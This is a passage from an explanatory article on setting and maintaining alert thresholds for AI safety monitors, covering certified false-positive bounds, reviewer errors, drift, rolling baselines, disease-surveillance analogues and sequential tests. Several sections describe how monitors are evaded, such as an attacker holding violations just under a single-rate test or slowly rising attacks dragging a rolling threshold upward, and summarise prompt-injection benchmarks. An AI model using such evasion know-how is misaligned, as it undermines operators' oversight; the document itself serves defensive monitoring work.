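1. Take the highest score in each unit and sort these scores from high to low.
2. For each rank *r*, calculate an upper limit on the false-positive rate of a threshold placed at the *r*-th highest score.
3. Choose the largest *r* whose limit is no higher than α, and flag only new units that score strictly above that threshold.
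4. If no rank qualifies, set no threshold.

The limit in step 2 does not depend on the shape of the benign score distribution. If scores never tie, the true false-positive rate at the *r*-th highest score follows a Beta(*r*, *m* − *r* + 1) distribution. The limit is the value this rate stays below with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. Gao credits the approach to earlier work on Neyman–Pearson classification, which aims to maximize detections under a fixed cap on false alarms.

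The highest score has the lowest limit, so a threshold is possible only if *r* = 1 qualifies. This requires

*m* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, this gives the minimums from earlier, such as 59 units for α = 5% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The minimum for α = 10% is 29. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the calibration set for split-up requests holds a tenth of 583 benign traces, or about 58, which meets the minimum for the benchmark's 10% budget but not for 5%.

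The conformal rule needs 999 records for α = 0.1%, but it limits only the average false-positive rate. An operator's own set of 999 records has a 37% chance of giving a rate above 0.1%. Gao's rule reduces that chance to 5% but needs three times as many records.

A reference set of the minimum size gives a higher threshold than the operator wanted, because the threshold must be set at the highest benign score. The next table shows the effect in the running example, where benign scores follow N(0,1), attack scores follow N(4,1) and α = 0.1%.

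| Clean units | Rank used as the threshold | Typical threshold | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 1st | 3.50 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 5th | 3.31 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 84th | 3.14 | 80% |
| Unlimited | – | 3.09 | 82% |

The units have to be independent. If an operator stages 60 tasks and runs each one 50 times, it has 3,000 runs but only 60 independent tasks, which is enough for a threshold at 5% but far too few for one at 0.1%. Collecting 50 conversations from each of 60 employees creates much the same problem, because one person's conversations tend to be alike.

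### How reviewer errors undo the certificate

The certificate assumes that the reference set is a fair sample of benign units. Reviewers can break that assumption by rejecting benign conversations that look like attacks. Suppose they wrongly reject only the highest-scoring 0.1% of benign conversations. The reference set then contains none of these conversations, so the threshold always falls below the correct one. The false-positive rate is certain to exceed 0.1%, although the chance of that stated in the certificate is 5%.

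If reviewers wrongly reject half of the 0.1% of benign conversations that the monitor scores highest, they make a mistake on only one benign conversation in 2,000. But with 2,995 clean units, this raises the chance of exceeding the target from 5% to 22%. Mistakes probably cluster among these conversations, because whatever makes a harmless conversation look suspicious to the monitor may also make it look suspicious to a person. Setting aside every conversation that reviewers cannot classify has the same effect as rejecting it.

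Attacks that reviewers miss lower the catch rate, though the limit on false positives still holds. If attacks make up 0.2% of traffic and reviewers miss a tenth of them, about one in 5,000 approved conversations is an attack. A reference set of 2,995 conversations then has a 45% chance of containing at least one. Because the highest score in the set becomes the threshold, a single missed attack can raise it. In the running example, if the threshold would otherwise be 3.50, one missed attack lowers the expected catch rate from 69% to about 45%.

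To be 95% sure that a set of 2,995 approved conversations contains no attacks, the operator would need an attack rate of at most one per 58,000 approved conversations. Few review teams could show that level of accuracy. It is more realistic to have reviewers check conversations from trusted users. If only one in 100,000 of those conversations is an attack and reviewers miss a tenth of the attacks, the chance that the set contains an attack is about 0.3%.

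Missed attacks also matter less in a larger set. With 100,000 conversations, the threshold is the 84th-highest score, so 20 missed attacks would lower the catch rate only from about 80% to 78%.

### Four tests of certified thresholds

Gao applied the rule to four datasets. In Models Under Pressure, the monitor looks for high-stakes requests. In the LASR data, it predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. In AgentDojo, an agent has just read a tool result that contains a planted instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out. In ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts whether a browser agent will fail a task in customer-management software.

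For each dataset, Gao compared a probe with a monitor that uses only information visible outside the model, and with a combination of the two. The table shows the results for the probe. The expected rate, *r*/(*m* + 1), is the average rate the threshold would give if the calibration and test units came from the same distribution.

| Dataset | Clean units | Target | Expected false-positive rate | Rate on test data | Catch rate |
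|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 50% |
| | | 10% | 4.3% | 2.0% | 65% |
| LASR | 372 | 5% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 72% |
| | | 10% | 7.5% | 8.7% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 5% | 2.0% | 0% | 5% |
| | | 10% | 5.0% | 18.7% | 53% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 5% or 10% | No threshold | – | – |

Models Under Pressure shows how a small reference set can make a threshold stricter than intended. With only 69 clean units, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate had to be set at the highest benign score. The probe then flagged only 1% of benign requests and caught half of the high-stakes ones. Combining it with the text-based monitor raised the catch rate to 64% while keeping the false-alarm rate below 5%.

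LASR had the most clean units. The probe stayed within both targets, but the monitor without access to activations flagged 11.8% at the 10% target. However, 207 of the 969 requests in the official test set also appear in the training data, and 52 of those are in the calibration set. On the 762 new requests, that monitor still flagged 10.5%, while the probe flagged 6.4%.

The 18.7% mentioned earlier came from AgentDojo, with a threshold meant to give 10%. The other two monitors did slightly worse, at 20.0% each. The calibration and test sets shared no user tasks, which may explain part of the mismatch.

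Having too few independent cases may also have contributed. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, but the experiment divided 583 cases among training, calibration and testing, so many cases must share a task. The 100 clean calibration cases could therefore provide only as much information as considerably fewer independent cases.

The false alarm rate also depended on the number of attempts in each case. Each AgentDojo case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a case counted as a false alarm if any harmless attempt raised an alert. When Gao recalculated the thresholds using one attempt per case, the combined monitor flagged 11.8% of benign cases instead of 20.0%. An operator who certifies a threshold for single runs can't assume that the false alarm rate will be the same for an agent that retries.

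A threshold can meet its false-positive target and still catch almost no attacks. At the 5% target on AgentDojo, the probe raised no false alarms but caught only 2 of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction. Another version of the probe caught none, despite an AUC of 0.92 on individual attempts. At the same target, the monitor without activations raised false alarms unevenly, flagging 2.7% of benign cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the chat program Slack.

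On ST-WebAgentBench, the monitors had no threshold, so they never raised an alert. Gao records this as a refusal to set a threshold, because the resulting false-positive rate of zero would otherwise look like a success.

### Tied scores and the lowest reachable rate

If many benign units share the top score, more clean data cannot lower the false-positive rate below their share unless the monitor flags nothing. Suppose a text monitor rates conversations from 1 to 10, and 2% of benign conversations score 10. The operator can flag at least 2% of benign conversations or none. Gao's rule stays valid because it flags only scores strictly above the threshold, but with a threshold of 10 it would flag nothing.

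Pramod and colleagues found much higher minimum false-positive rates when they tested monitors on prompt injection. Any threshold that flagged anything had a false-positive rate of at least 63% for one monitor and 86% for another. Both scored the content of the conversation. In the benign traces, a tool returns the planted instruction and the agent ignores it, so the conversation contains the same alarming text whether or not the agent obeys. A monitor that was given the same conversations but scored the agent's actions caught 99.7% of the injections within the 10% budget.

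A fairly small clean sample is enough to find such a floor. If 2% of benign units have the top score, a sample of 149 clean units has a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

Averaging several ratings breaks some ties. With five ratings per message, a ten-point scale gives 46 possible averages. Pramod and colleagues averaged five ratings and still found the 63% floor, because averaging does not help when the monitor consistently gives a harmless run a top score. Flagging a random share of the tied units would meet any budget but could miss most attacks. If 2% of benign conversations and 80% of attacks score 10, a 0.1% budget allows the operator to flag one in twenty of the conversations that score 10, which catches 4% of attacks.

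### From the reference set to live traffic

A certified threshold applies to units like those in the reference set. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured how much this matters for a detector of adversarial images, which contain small changes meant to fool an image classifier. They built the detector using only benign images, with separate images for training it, putting its two component scores on a common scale, and setting the threshold. Without that separation, the threshold could be too low, because a detector tends to give its own training images unusually low scores.

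A threshold meant to flag 5% of images flagged 5.58% of 5,000 new images from the same source. When the benign images changed severely, thresholds set on clean data from the old source could flag too many of them, even if that data had been carefully checked. Yun and colleagues then set new thresholds using benign examples of the changed images, which brought the rate to between 4.50% and 5.36% across five such changes.

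An operator can partly check a reference-based threshold by watching the flag rate on live traffic. If the threshold flags 2% of traffic when the target was 0.1%, either attacks are common or honest users differ from the reference set. Reading a random sample of the alerts should show which.

#### Clean images replaced with defective ones

Factories have a similar problem when lighting or camera positions change between production lots. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) adapts existing defect detectors to a new lot using up to eight images of products verified as normal. It treats the differences among those images at each position as irrelevant variation, and removes the same kind of variation from every image before the detector scores it.

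To test what happens when the verification fails, Han and colleagues replaced some of the eight normal images with images of defective products. The table shows the average change across nine detector configurations, compared with no correction. Detection is the AUC for telling defective images from normal ones, and localisation measures how well the detector marks the defect within the image. Two configurations count as zero in the detection column because the method cannot change their image-level scores.

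| Defective images among the eight | Change in detection (points) | Change in localisation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +14.3 | +3.6 |
| 1 | +11.7 | +2.1 |
| 2 | +8.8 | 0.0 |
| 3 | +4.4 | −1.2 |
| 4 | +1.3 | −3.5 |

Each defective image makes real defects look more like irrelevant variation, so the method removes part of the signal it should keep. With four defective images, two of the detectors were worse at detection than without the correction.

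SPARC corrects the features that a detector reads and does not set a threshold, so it still improved detection on average when half of the reference images were bad. An alert threshold is more sensitive, and one missed attack among 2,995 conversations can move it a long way. Han and colleagues suggest that a factory with few defects might skip the verification and use the first images from each lot, though they have not tested this on an unfiltered stream. An AI operator could perhaps tolerate some unverified data when adapting a monitor's inputs in this way, but would still need cleaner data to set the threshold.

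### Estimating the contamination rate

A clean sample can also help the operator estimate the share of attacks in the log, a problem statisticians call mixture proportion estimation. It gives the smallest share that fits the log, whereas the earlier bound based on known attacks gave the largest.

Suppose 99.9% of clean records score 0.90 or less, but only 99.7% of the log does. If benign records make up a fraction 1 − ε of the log, they alone should put (1 − ε) × 99.9% of it at or below 0.90. That cannot be more than 99.7%, so ε must be at least 0.2%. For any range of scores,

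ε ≥ 1 − (share of the log in the range) / (share of clean records in the range)

The operator can use whichever range gives the highest bound. In this example, the earlier limit of α/ε means that a threshold that flags 0.1% of the log can catch at most half of the attacks in it, so the operator knows not to set the threshold that way.

The true rate can be higher than the bound, because attacks that score below 0.90 are mistaken for benign records. The best bound equals ε only if attacks become vanishingly rare compared with benign records somewhere on the scale. This condition, called irreducibility, means that no part of the attack distribution is a scaled-down copy of the benign one. In the running example, the ratio of attack density to benign density at score *x* is e^(4*x* − 8), which approaches zero as scores fall, so the condition holds. It fails if some attacks have the same distribution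 of scores as benign records. If all attacks had that distribution, the bound would be zero however many there were.

An upper bound needs a further assumption about the monitor. In this example, 0.1% of clean records and 0.3% of the log score above 0.90. If a fraction *c* of attacks does too, then

ε = (0.3% − 0.1%) / (*c* − 0.1%)

An operator who is confident that *c* is at least 60% can conclude that ε is between 0.2% and 0.33%.

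These figures ignore sampling error, which is large when the clean sample is small. If 3 of 3,000 clean records score above 0.90, the true share could plausibly be as high as 0.26%, so the operator can be 95% confident only that ε is at least 0.04%. If 30 of 30,000 do, this lower bound on ε rises to about 0.16%. Sampling error in a log of a million records is negligible by comparison.

The method also counts any difference between the clean sample and honest live traffic as contamination. If the clean sample came from employees, then for the service with 2,000 chemistry teachers the method would estimate that at least 0.2% of the log was attacks, even though the log contained none. More records from the same employees would make the operator more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

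## Updating the threshold during deployment

A threshold set from clean records suits the traffic those records came from, but benign scores shift as new customers arrive and the company releases new models. An operator can freeze the threshold, which will then fit the traffic less well over time, or keep recalculating it from recent traffic. Recalculating keeps the threshold current, but if attacks have increased without anyone noticing, it also adjusts the threshold to them.

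### Rising scores and rising attacks

In the running example, benign scores follow N(0,1) and attack scores follow N(4,1). Suppose the service handles a million conversations a week, and both thresholds start at 3.09, which flags 0.1% of benign traffic. Each week the operator resets the rolling threshold to the score that 0.1% of the conversations in the previous week's log exceeded.

Suppose there are no attacks, but benign scores rise by 0.1 a week. After six weeks, the frozen threshold flags about 6,400 benign conversations a week rather than 1,000. The rolling threshold is always a week behind, so it flags about 1,390. If a new model instead lowered every score by 0.6, the frozen threshold would flag only about 110 benign conversations a week, and its catch rate would fall from 82% to 62%.

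Now suppose benign scores stay the same and attacks rise by 500 a week, starting from none in week 1.

| Week | Attacks | Rolling threshold | Alerts | Catch rate | Alerts with frozen threshold | Catch rate with frozen threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 3.09 | 1,410 | 82% | 1,410 | 82% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3.23 | 1,390 | 78% | 1,820 | 82% |
| 4 | 1,500 | 3.44 | 1,360 | 71% | 2,230 | 82% |
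| 5 | 2,000 | 3.74 | 1,300 | 60% | 2,640 | 82% |
| 6 | 2,500 | 4.03 | 1,240 | 49% | 3,040 | 82% |
| 7 | 3,000 | 4.26 | 1,200 | 40% | 3,450 | 82% |

Week 7 has six times as many attacks as week 2, yet the rolling threshold raises fewer alerts. The frozen threshold raises more than three times as many alerts as the operator planned for. The extra alerts burden reviewers but also serve as a warning. Nobody in this example is trying to move the threshold, unlike the simulated attacker who increased junk traffic slightly each week to poison a network detector.

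Slower updates only delay the problem. If the operator pooled the previous four weeks, the catch rate in week 7 would be 54% instead of 40%. If attacks then stayed at 3,000 a week, the catch rate would settle at 33% with either window.

Reviewers can't tell from the alert count alone whether benign scores or attacks are rising. In both cases, the rolling threshold raises roughly 1,200 to 1,400 alerts a week and the frozen threshold's count climbs. As with the robust and percentile limits, reviewers can find the cause by reading a sample of the conversations that score between the two thresholds. In week 7, about 2,250 conversations fall in this range, and 56% of them are attacks. If only benign scores had risen, none of them would be attacks. A sample of twenty would normally be enough to tell the two cases apart.

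### Self-starting charts

Self-starting charts are an extreme form of rolling limits. They compare each new measurement with the average and standard deviation of all earlier ones, then include it in the calculation for the next. Jones-Farmer and colleagues consider these charts useful only when data arrive slowly and there is too little history to set limits, as in low-volume manufacturing. A newly launched agent that completes a few tasks a day might meet these conditions, but a busy chat service would not.

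An early shift in an agent's behavior can distort the limits. Suppose an agent's average suspicion score, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, is 95, 105, 100, 90 and 110 on its first five days. It then starts to misbehave, and the average is 130 every day. Allowing for the uncertainty in the estimates, the first bad day is 3.5 standard deviations from the earlier average. The chart doesn't signal, because with only five earlier days the threshold must be about 6.6 to match the false-alarm rate of ordinary three-standard-deviation limits. The next two bad days are only 1.6 and 1.3 standard deviations out, because each bad day added to the baseline raises the average and widens the spread.

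If the same shift had come after 50 ordinary days with the same average and spread, the first two bad days would have been 3.8 and 3.3 standard deviations from the average. Both exceed the limit of about 3.2 for that much data.

Hawkins and Maboudou-Tchao suggested running such a chart backwards as well. Suppose the agent misbehaved on its first three days and then behaved for 50. A forward run uses the bad days to define normal behaviour, whereas a backward run covers the 50 ordinary days first, so the bad days stand out.

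If the misbehaviour began later and is still going on, the backward chart starts with bad days and may signal when it reaches the good ones. The operator then knows that something changed, but has to read the records to find out whether the bad days came before or after the change. Sullivan and Jones proposed a different remedy: a full study of the past data once enough has accumulated.

### Shifts inside the baseline

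With a longer history, an operator can search the whole baseline for a shift before pooling it. A change-point test compares the averages before and after every possible date and finds the date where they differ most relative to chance variation. Jones-Farmer and colleagues recommend such tests for sustained changes rather than scattered outliers.

The test needs a measurement that attacks can change, such as the number of conversations above a fixed score. The share of traffic above each week's 99.9th percentile doesn't work, because it is always 0.1% by definition. Suppose a 12-week baseline contains 500 attacks a week from week 9 onward. About 1,000 conversations a week score above 3.09 in the first eight weeks, and about 1,410 in the last four. If the counts vary only by chance, that difference is about 20 standard errors. Real traffic varies more, but even if the weekly count had a standard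 deviation of 150, the difference would be about 4.5 standard errors.

With 50 attacks a week instead of 500, the difference shrinks to about two standard errors. A search over 11 possible dates can easily produce a difference that large by chance.

In the 500-attack example, pooling all 12 weeks would lower the catch rate only from 82% to about 81%. The date of the jump is more useful because it narrows down which records to read. A new model version could cause the same jump, so the operator has to find the cause before choosing which weeks to keep.

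### Gaps and weights in disease surveillance

Health agencies face a similar problem when detecting outbreaks. Last week's cases become part of this week's baseline, so an outbreak that nobody noticed can make the next one look normal. The agencies monitor case counts rather than scores, so an AI operator could apply their detection methods to the daily number of alerts from a frozen threshold.

#### The CDC's two-day gap

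The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed the Early Aberration Reporting System, or EARS. Interest in methods that need little history grew after the anthrax letters of 2001, and EARS includes three of them:

- **C1** flags a day if its count exceeds the average of the previous seven days by three standard deviations.
- **C2** uses the same rule but skips the two most recent days, so its baseline runs from nine days ago to three days ago.
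- **C3** uses the C2 baseline but combines the last three days. As *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* sets out, it adds up the amounts by which each day's C2 value exceeds 1, and signals if the total is above 2.

*Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* calls the two skipped days a guard band. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009) say in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* that it is meant to keep the start of an outbreak out of the baseline.

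Suppose a monitor raises 90, 110, 95, 105, 100, 90 and 110 alerts on seven ordinary days. A wave of attacks then brings the count to 115, 125 and 135 over the next three days. On the third day of the wave, the C1 baseline includes the first two attack days, which raise its limit to 142. The C2 baseline contains only the ordinary days, so its limit is 126. Only C2 flags the third day's 135 alerts.

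*Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* (Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues, 2005) tested these rules on 56,000 artificial series of daily counts, most of them with outbreaks added. C1 detected 60% of the outbreaks, C2 71% and C3 82%. In the series without outbreaks, C1 and C2 each left 97.2% of days unflagged. C2 differs from C1 only in leaving a gap between the baseline and the day being tested, so the gap improved detection by 11 percentage points without a visible increase in false alarms. A method that compared recent counts with the previous five years detected only 44% of the outbreaks.

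A gap protects the baseline only from outbreaks that began within the gap. In the weekly example, skipping the two most recent weeks would base week 7's threshold on week 4, which already had 1,500 attacks. The catch rate would be 60% instead of 40%, still well below 82%. The gap should therefore be at least as long as the operator usually takes to discover an attack. A two-day gap would have been far too short in the case where criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks.

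Tokars and colleagues later improved C2 while holding its alert rate at 1%. They added artificial one-day increases to records from US military clinics and hospital emergency departments, and measured how many the method detected. For the military data, detection rose in steps:

| Change to C2 | Added increases detected |
|---|---|
| Original method | 40.6% |
| Adjust for total visits | 43.9% |
| Also use a minimum standard deviation of 1 | 70.8% |
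| Also lengthen the baseline from 7 to 28 days | 79.4% |
| Also separate weekdays from weekends and holidays | 82.0% |

In the emergency department data, the best version raised detection from 40.2% to 64.8%. These results favour a longer baseline, but the study tested one-day increases, which cannot contaminate a baseline for long. It doesn't show how a 28-day baseline would perform during an outbreak that grows for a month. Tokars and colleagues also point out that their 1% rate covers all alerts, not just false ones, because they did not remove real outbreaks from the data.

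#### Down-weighting in the Farrington algorithm

In England and Wales, the health authorities kept past outbreaks in the baseline but gave them less weight. *A Statistical Algorithm for the Early Detection of Outbreaks of Infectious Disease* (Farrington, Andrews and colleagues, 1996) describes the system. It fits a regression to several years of weekly counts, reducing the influence of past weeks with unusually high counts, and flags the current week if its count is far above the prediction.

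That reduction depends on the week's residual, a standardised measure of how far its count lay from the fitted value. If the residual is above a cutoff, the algorithm divides the week's weight by the square of the residual, so a week with a residual of 5 counts one twenty-fifth as much as an ordinary week.

Originally, weeks with residuals above 1 were given less weight. *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems* (Noufaily, Enki and colleagues, 2012) found that this cutoff produced too many false alarms. If residuals are roughly normal, about 16% of weeks exceed 1 even without an outbreak, and reducing their weight makes normal variation look smaller than it is, much as automatic trimming does. The current cutoff is 2.58, which only about 0.5% of ordinary weeks exceed. Noufaily and colleagues also tried reducing the weight of weeks that had raised an alarm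 at the time, and got broadly equivalent results.

Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, compared the old and new versions on 959 diseases. To get realistic data with known outbreaks, they split each disease's history into ordinary counts and apparent outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by a year, and added the two series back together.

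| | Original algorithm | New version, negative binomial threshold | New version, quasi-Poisson threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1.63% | 0.76% | 0.87% |
| Outbreaks detected | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| Outbreaks of seven weeks or more detected | 83% | 83% | 81% |

The new versions halved the false alarms but missed somewhat more outbreaks, mostly short ones. They were also slower. For outbreaks of 11 weeks or more, their average delay was over 2.4 weeks, compared with 1.3 for the original. Besides changing the cutoff, the new versions used many more baseline weeks and always fitted a trend, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights.

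Down-weighting works for outbreaks that end. If attacks continue at the same rate throughout the baseline, the regression fits them as ordinary counts, so no week has a large residual and every week keeps its full weight.

COVID-19 made a five-year baseline nearly useless. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK Health Security Agency switched to a baseline of daily counts from 15 to 56 days earlier, which left a two-week gap before the present. The agency could not measure how many real surges the method caught, because nobody knew when the surges had occurred.

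At first, the agency adjusted case counts for the number of tests. When schools began mass testing in March 2021, the number of tests jumped and then fell, and this change triggered red warnings in many areas. The agency dropped the adjustment. An AI operator who divides alerts by total traffic could have the same problem when a promotion brings in a burst of harmless conversations.

### A limit fixed in advance

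Even with gaps and weights, the operator still learns what is normal from traffic. The alternative is to choose beforehand the highest acceptable rate of some event, such as a confirmed policy violation in an agent's task, and test whether the actual rate exceeds it.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, shows why such a test has to continue after launch. An attacker can wait until a system passes its assessment and then interfere. In one experiment on simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, the system passed all 48 assessments. After each one, Singh ran four more tasks, both with and without an attack. The system broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks with the attack and in none of 191 without it.

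#### The statistic

Singh's monitor records whether each task ends in a violation. Let *p*₀ be the limit, *H* the planned number of tasks, *t* the number completed so far and *K* the number of violations among them. The statistic is

*M* = (1/*H*) × Σⱼ (*r*ⱼ/*p*₀)ᴷ × ((1 − *r*ⱼ)/(1 − *p*₀))ᵗ⁻ᴷ

The sum runs over *H* possible violation rates *r*ⱼ, evenly spaced between *p*₀ and 1. Each term measures how much better its rate *r*ⱼ fits the results than *p*₀ does. If *M* reaches 1/δ (20 when δ = 5%), the monitor raises an alarm and the deployment stops permanently.

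A term with *p*₀ = 1% and *r* = 2% doubles with every violation and is multiplied by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99, after every task without one. If the true violation rate is 1%, the term's expected value stays the same, and if the rate is lower, it falls. The same is true of every term, so *M* starts at 1 and its expected value never rises. Ville's inequality then implies that *M* has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the operator checks it. The tasks need not be independent, as long as the chance of a violation, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds *p*₀.

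The average over many rates matters because an attacker can evade a monitor with only one term. In this example, the single term tends to shrink whenever the true rate is below about 1.44%, so an attacker could hold the rate at 1.4% and probably never trigger an alarm. With the average, Singh proves a limit on the number of violations above *p*₀*t*, whatever the attacker does. For *p*₀ = 20% and δ = 5%, the limit is about 75 excess violations in 1,000 tasks and 258 in 10,000, so it grows much more slowly than the number of tasks.

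This limit is weak for rare events. With *p*₀ = 0.1% and a million tasks, it allows about 11,500 violations beyond the 1,000 expected at *p*₀. The false-alarm guarantee still holds at such rates, but the guarantee about attacks is of little use.

#### The experiment

Singh tested the monitor against an attacker who knew its rule and could see its current value. Each of 48 deployments had 24 tasks.

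| | Violations per deployment |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 12.00 |
| Monitor with one alternative rate | 4.71 |
| Monitor with the average over many rates | 3.81 |

The averaged monitor stopped 45 of the 48 deployments with an attack, and neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 deployments without one. Part of the improvement came from stopping early, since the average number of tasks completed fell from 24 to about 12. Violations per completed task fell less, from 0.50 to about 0.31. Permanently stopping a deployment is also a drastic response for a service with many honest users.

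#### Choosing the limit

The false-alarm guarantee requires *p*₀ to be at least the true violation rate without attacks. If an operator sets *p*₀ at 1% and honest use produces violations in 2% of tasks, the monitor will eventually stop a service that nobody has attacked. If *p*₀ is too high, attackers can cause extra violations without exceeding it. In an earlier AgentDojo test, Singh used 16.8%, an upper confidence limit based on 20 unattacked tasks with no violations. An attacker could cause 168 violations in 1,000 tasks at that rate.

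Estimating *p*₀ from a contaminated log reintroduces the original problem. If a fifth of past tasks contained violations because of unnoticed attacks, a limit of 20% would meet the false-alarm guarantee but allow the same attacks to continue indefinitely. The operator can avoid this by taking the limit from a written policy or from tasks known to be clean. Violations must also be observed reliably. If *K* counts only the violations that a drifting monitor flags, it will miss attacks that evade the monitor.

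### Refitting after an alarm

Once reviewers have confirmed the change behind an alarm, the operator has to decide what the monitor should treat as normal from then on. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) tested a full cycle of alarm, review and repair on Llama-Guard-3, a classifier that labels chatbot exchanges safe or unsafe. They added probes that estimate the chance that each label is wrong. Their monitor raises an alarm when doubtful labels become more common than in a reference sample.

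Each simulated attack campaign added material from a harm category absent from the probes' training data, and this material grew from zero to 30% of traffic. The monitor detected all 100 campaigns, when the material made up a median of 11.5% of traffic, and raised false alarms on 14 of 90 clean streams. These campaigns are very large for a public chat service, so the study provides little evidence about attacks that make up a thousandth of traffic.

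After an alarm, Sandoval and Topcu had a language-model judge label 300 fresh exchanges, then used those labels to refit the probes. They accepted the new probes if, on another 300 exchanges, neither the catch rate nor the rate of wrongly blocked exchanges was more than five percentage points worse than before the campaign. Otherwise they added more labels, up to a fixed budget. The procedure succeeded in 79 of 100 cases, but the catch rate improved in only 44 of those, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, so in many cases the old probes were still good enough.

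In five sequences of campaigns, Sandoval and Topcu then added the new attack material to the reference sample, in the share it had reached when the alarm went off. In one sequence, the reference sample was 54% attack material after four additions, and the fifth campaign, on fraud, raised no alarm. In another, it was 43% after three additions, and a campaign on material harm raised no alarm. The monitor had detected both categories in every run with a clean reference sample. Without an alarm there was no review, so nobody had labels to show whether the missed campaigns did any harm.

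Those reference samples contained no hidden attacks, because the alarms had already exposed each campaign. An operator could instead keep confirmed attacks out of the reference sample. The monitor would then keep raising alarms while an old campaign continued, which would be a nuisance if the classifier already handled that campaign well, but the next campaign would still stand out.

Each repair also resets the standard for accepting the next one to the new probes' results, with the same five-point tolerance. Four repairs could therefore lower the catch rate by up to 20 points without failing a test. Comparing every repair with the results from before the first campaign would prevent that.
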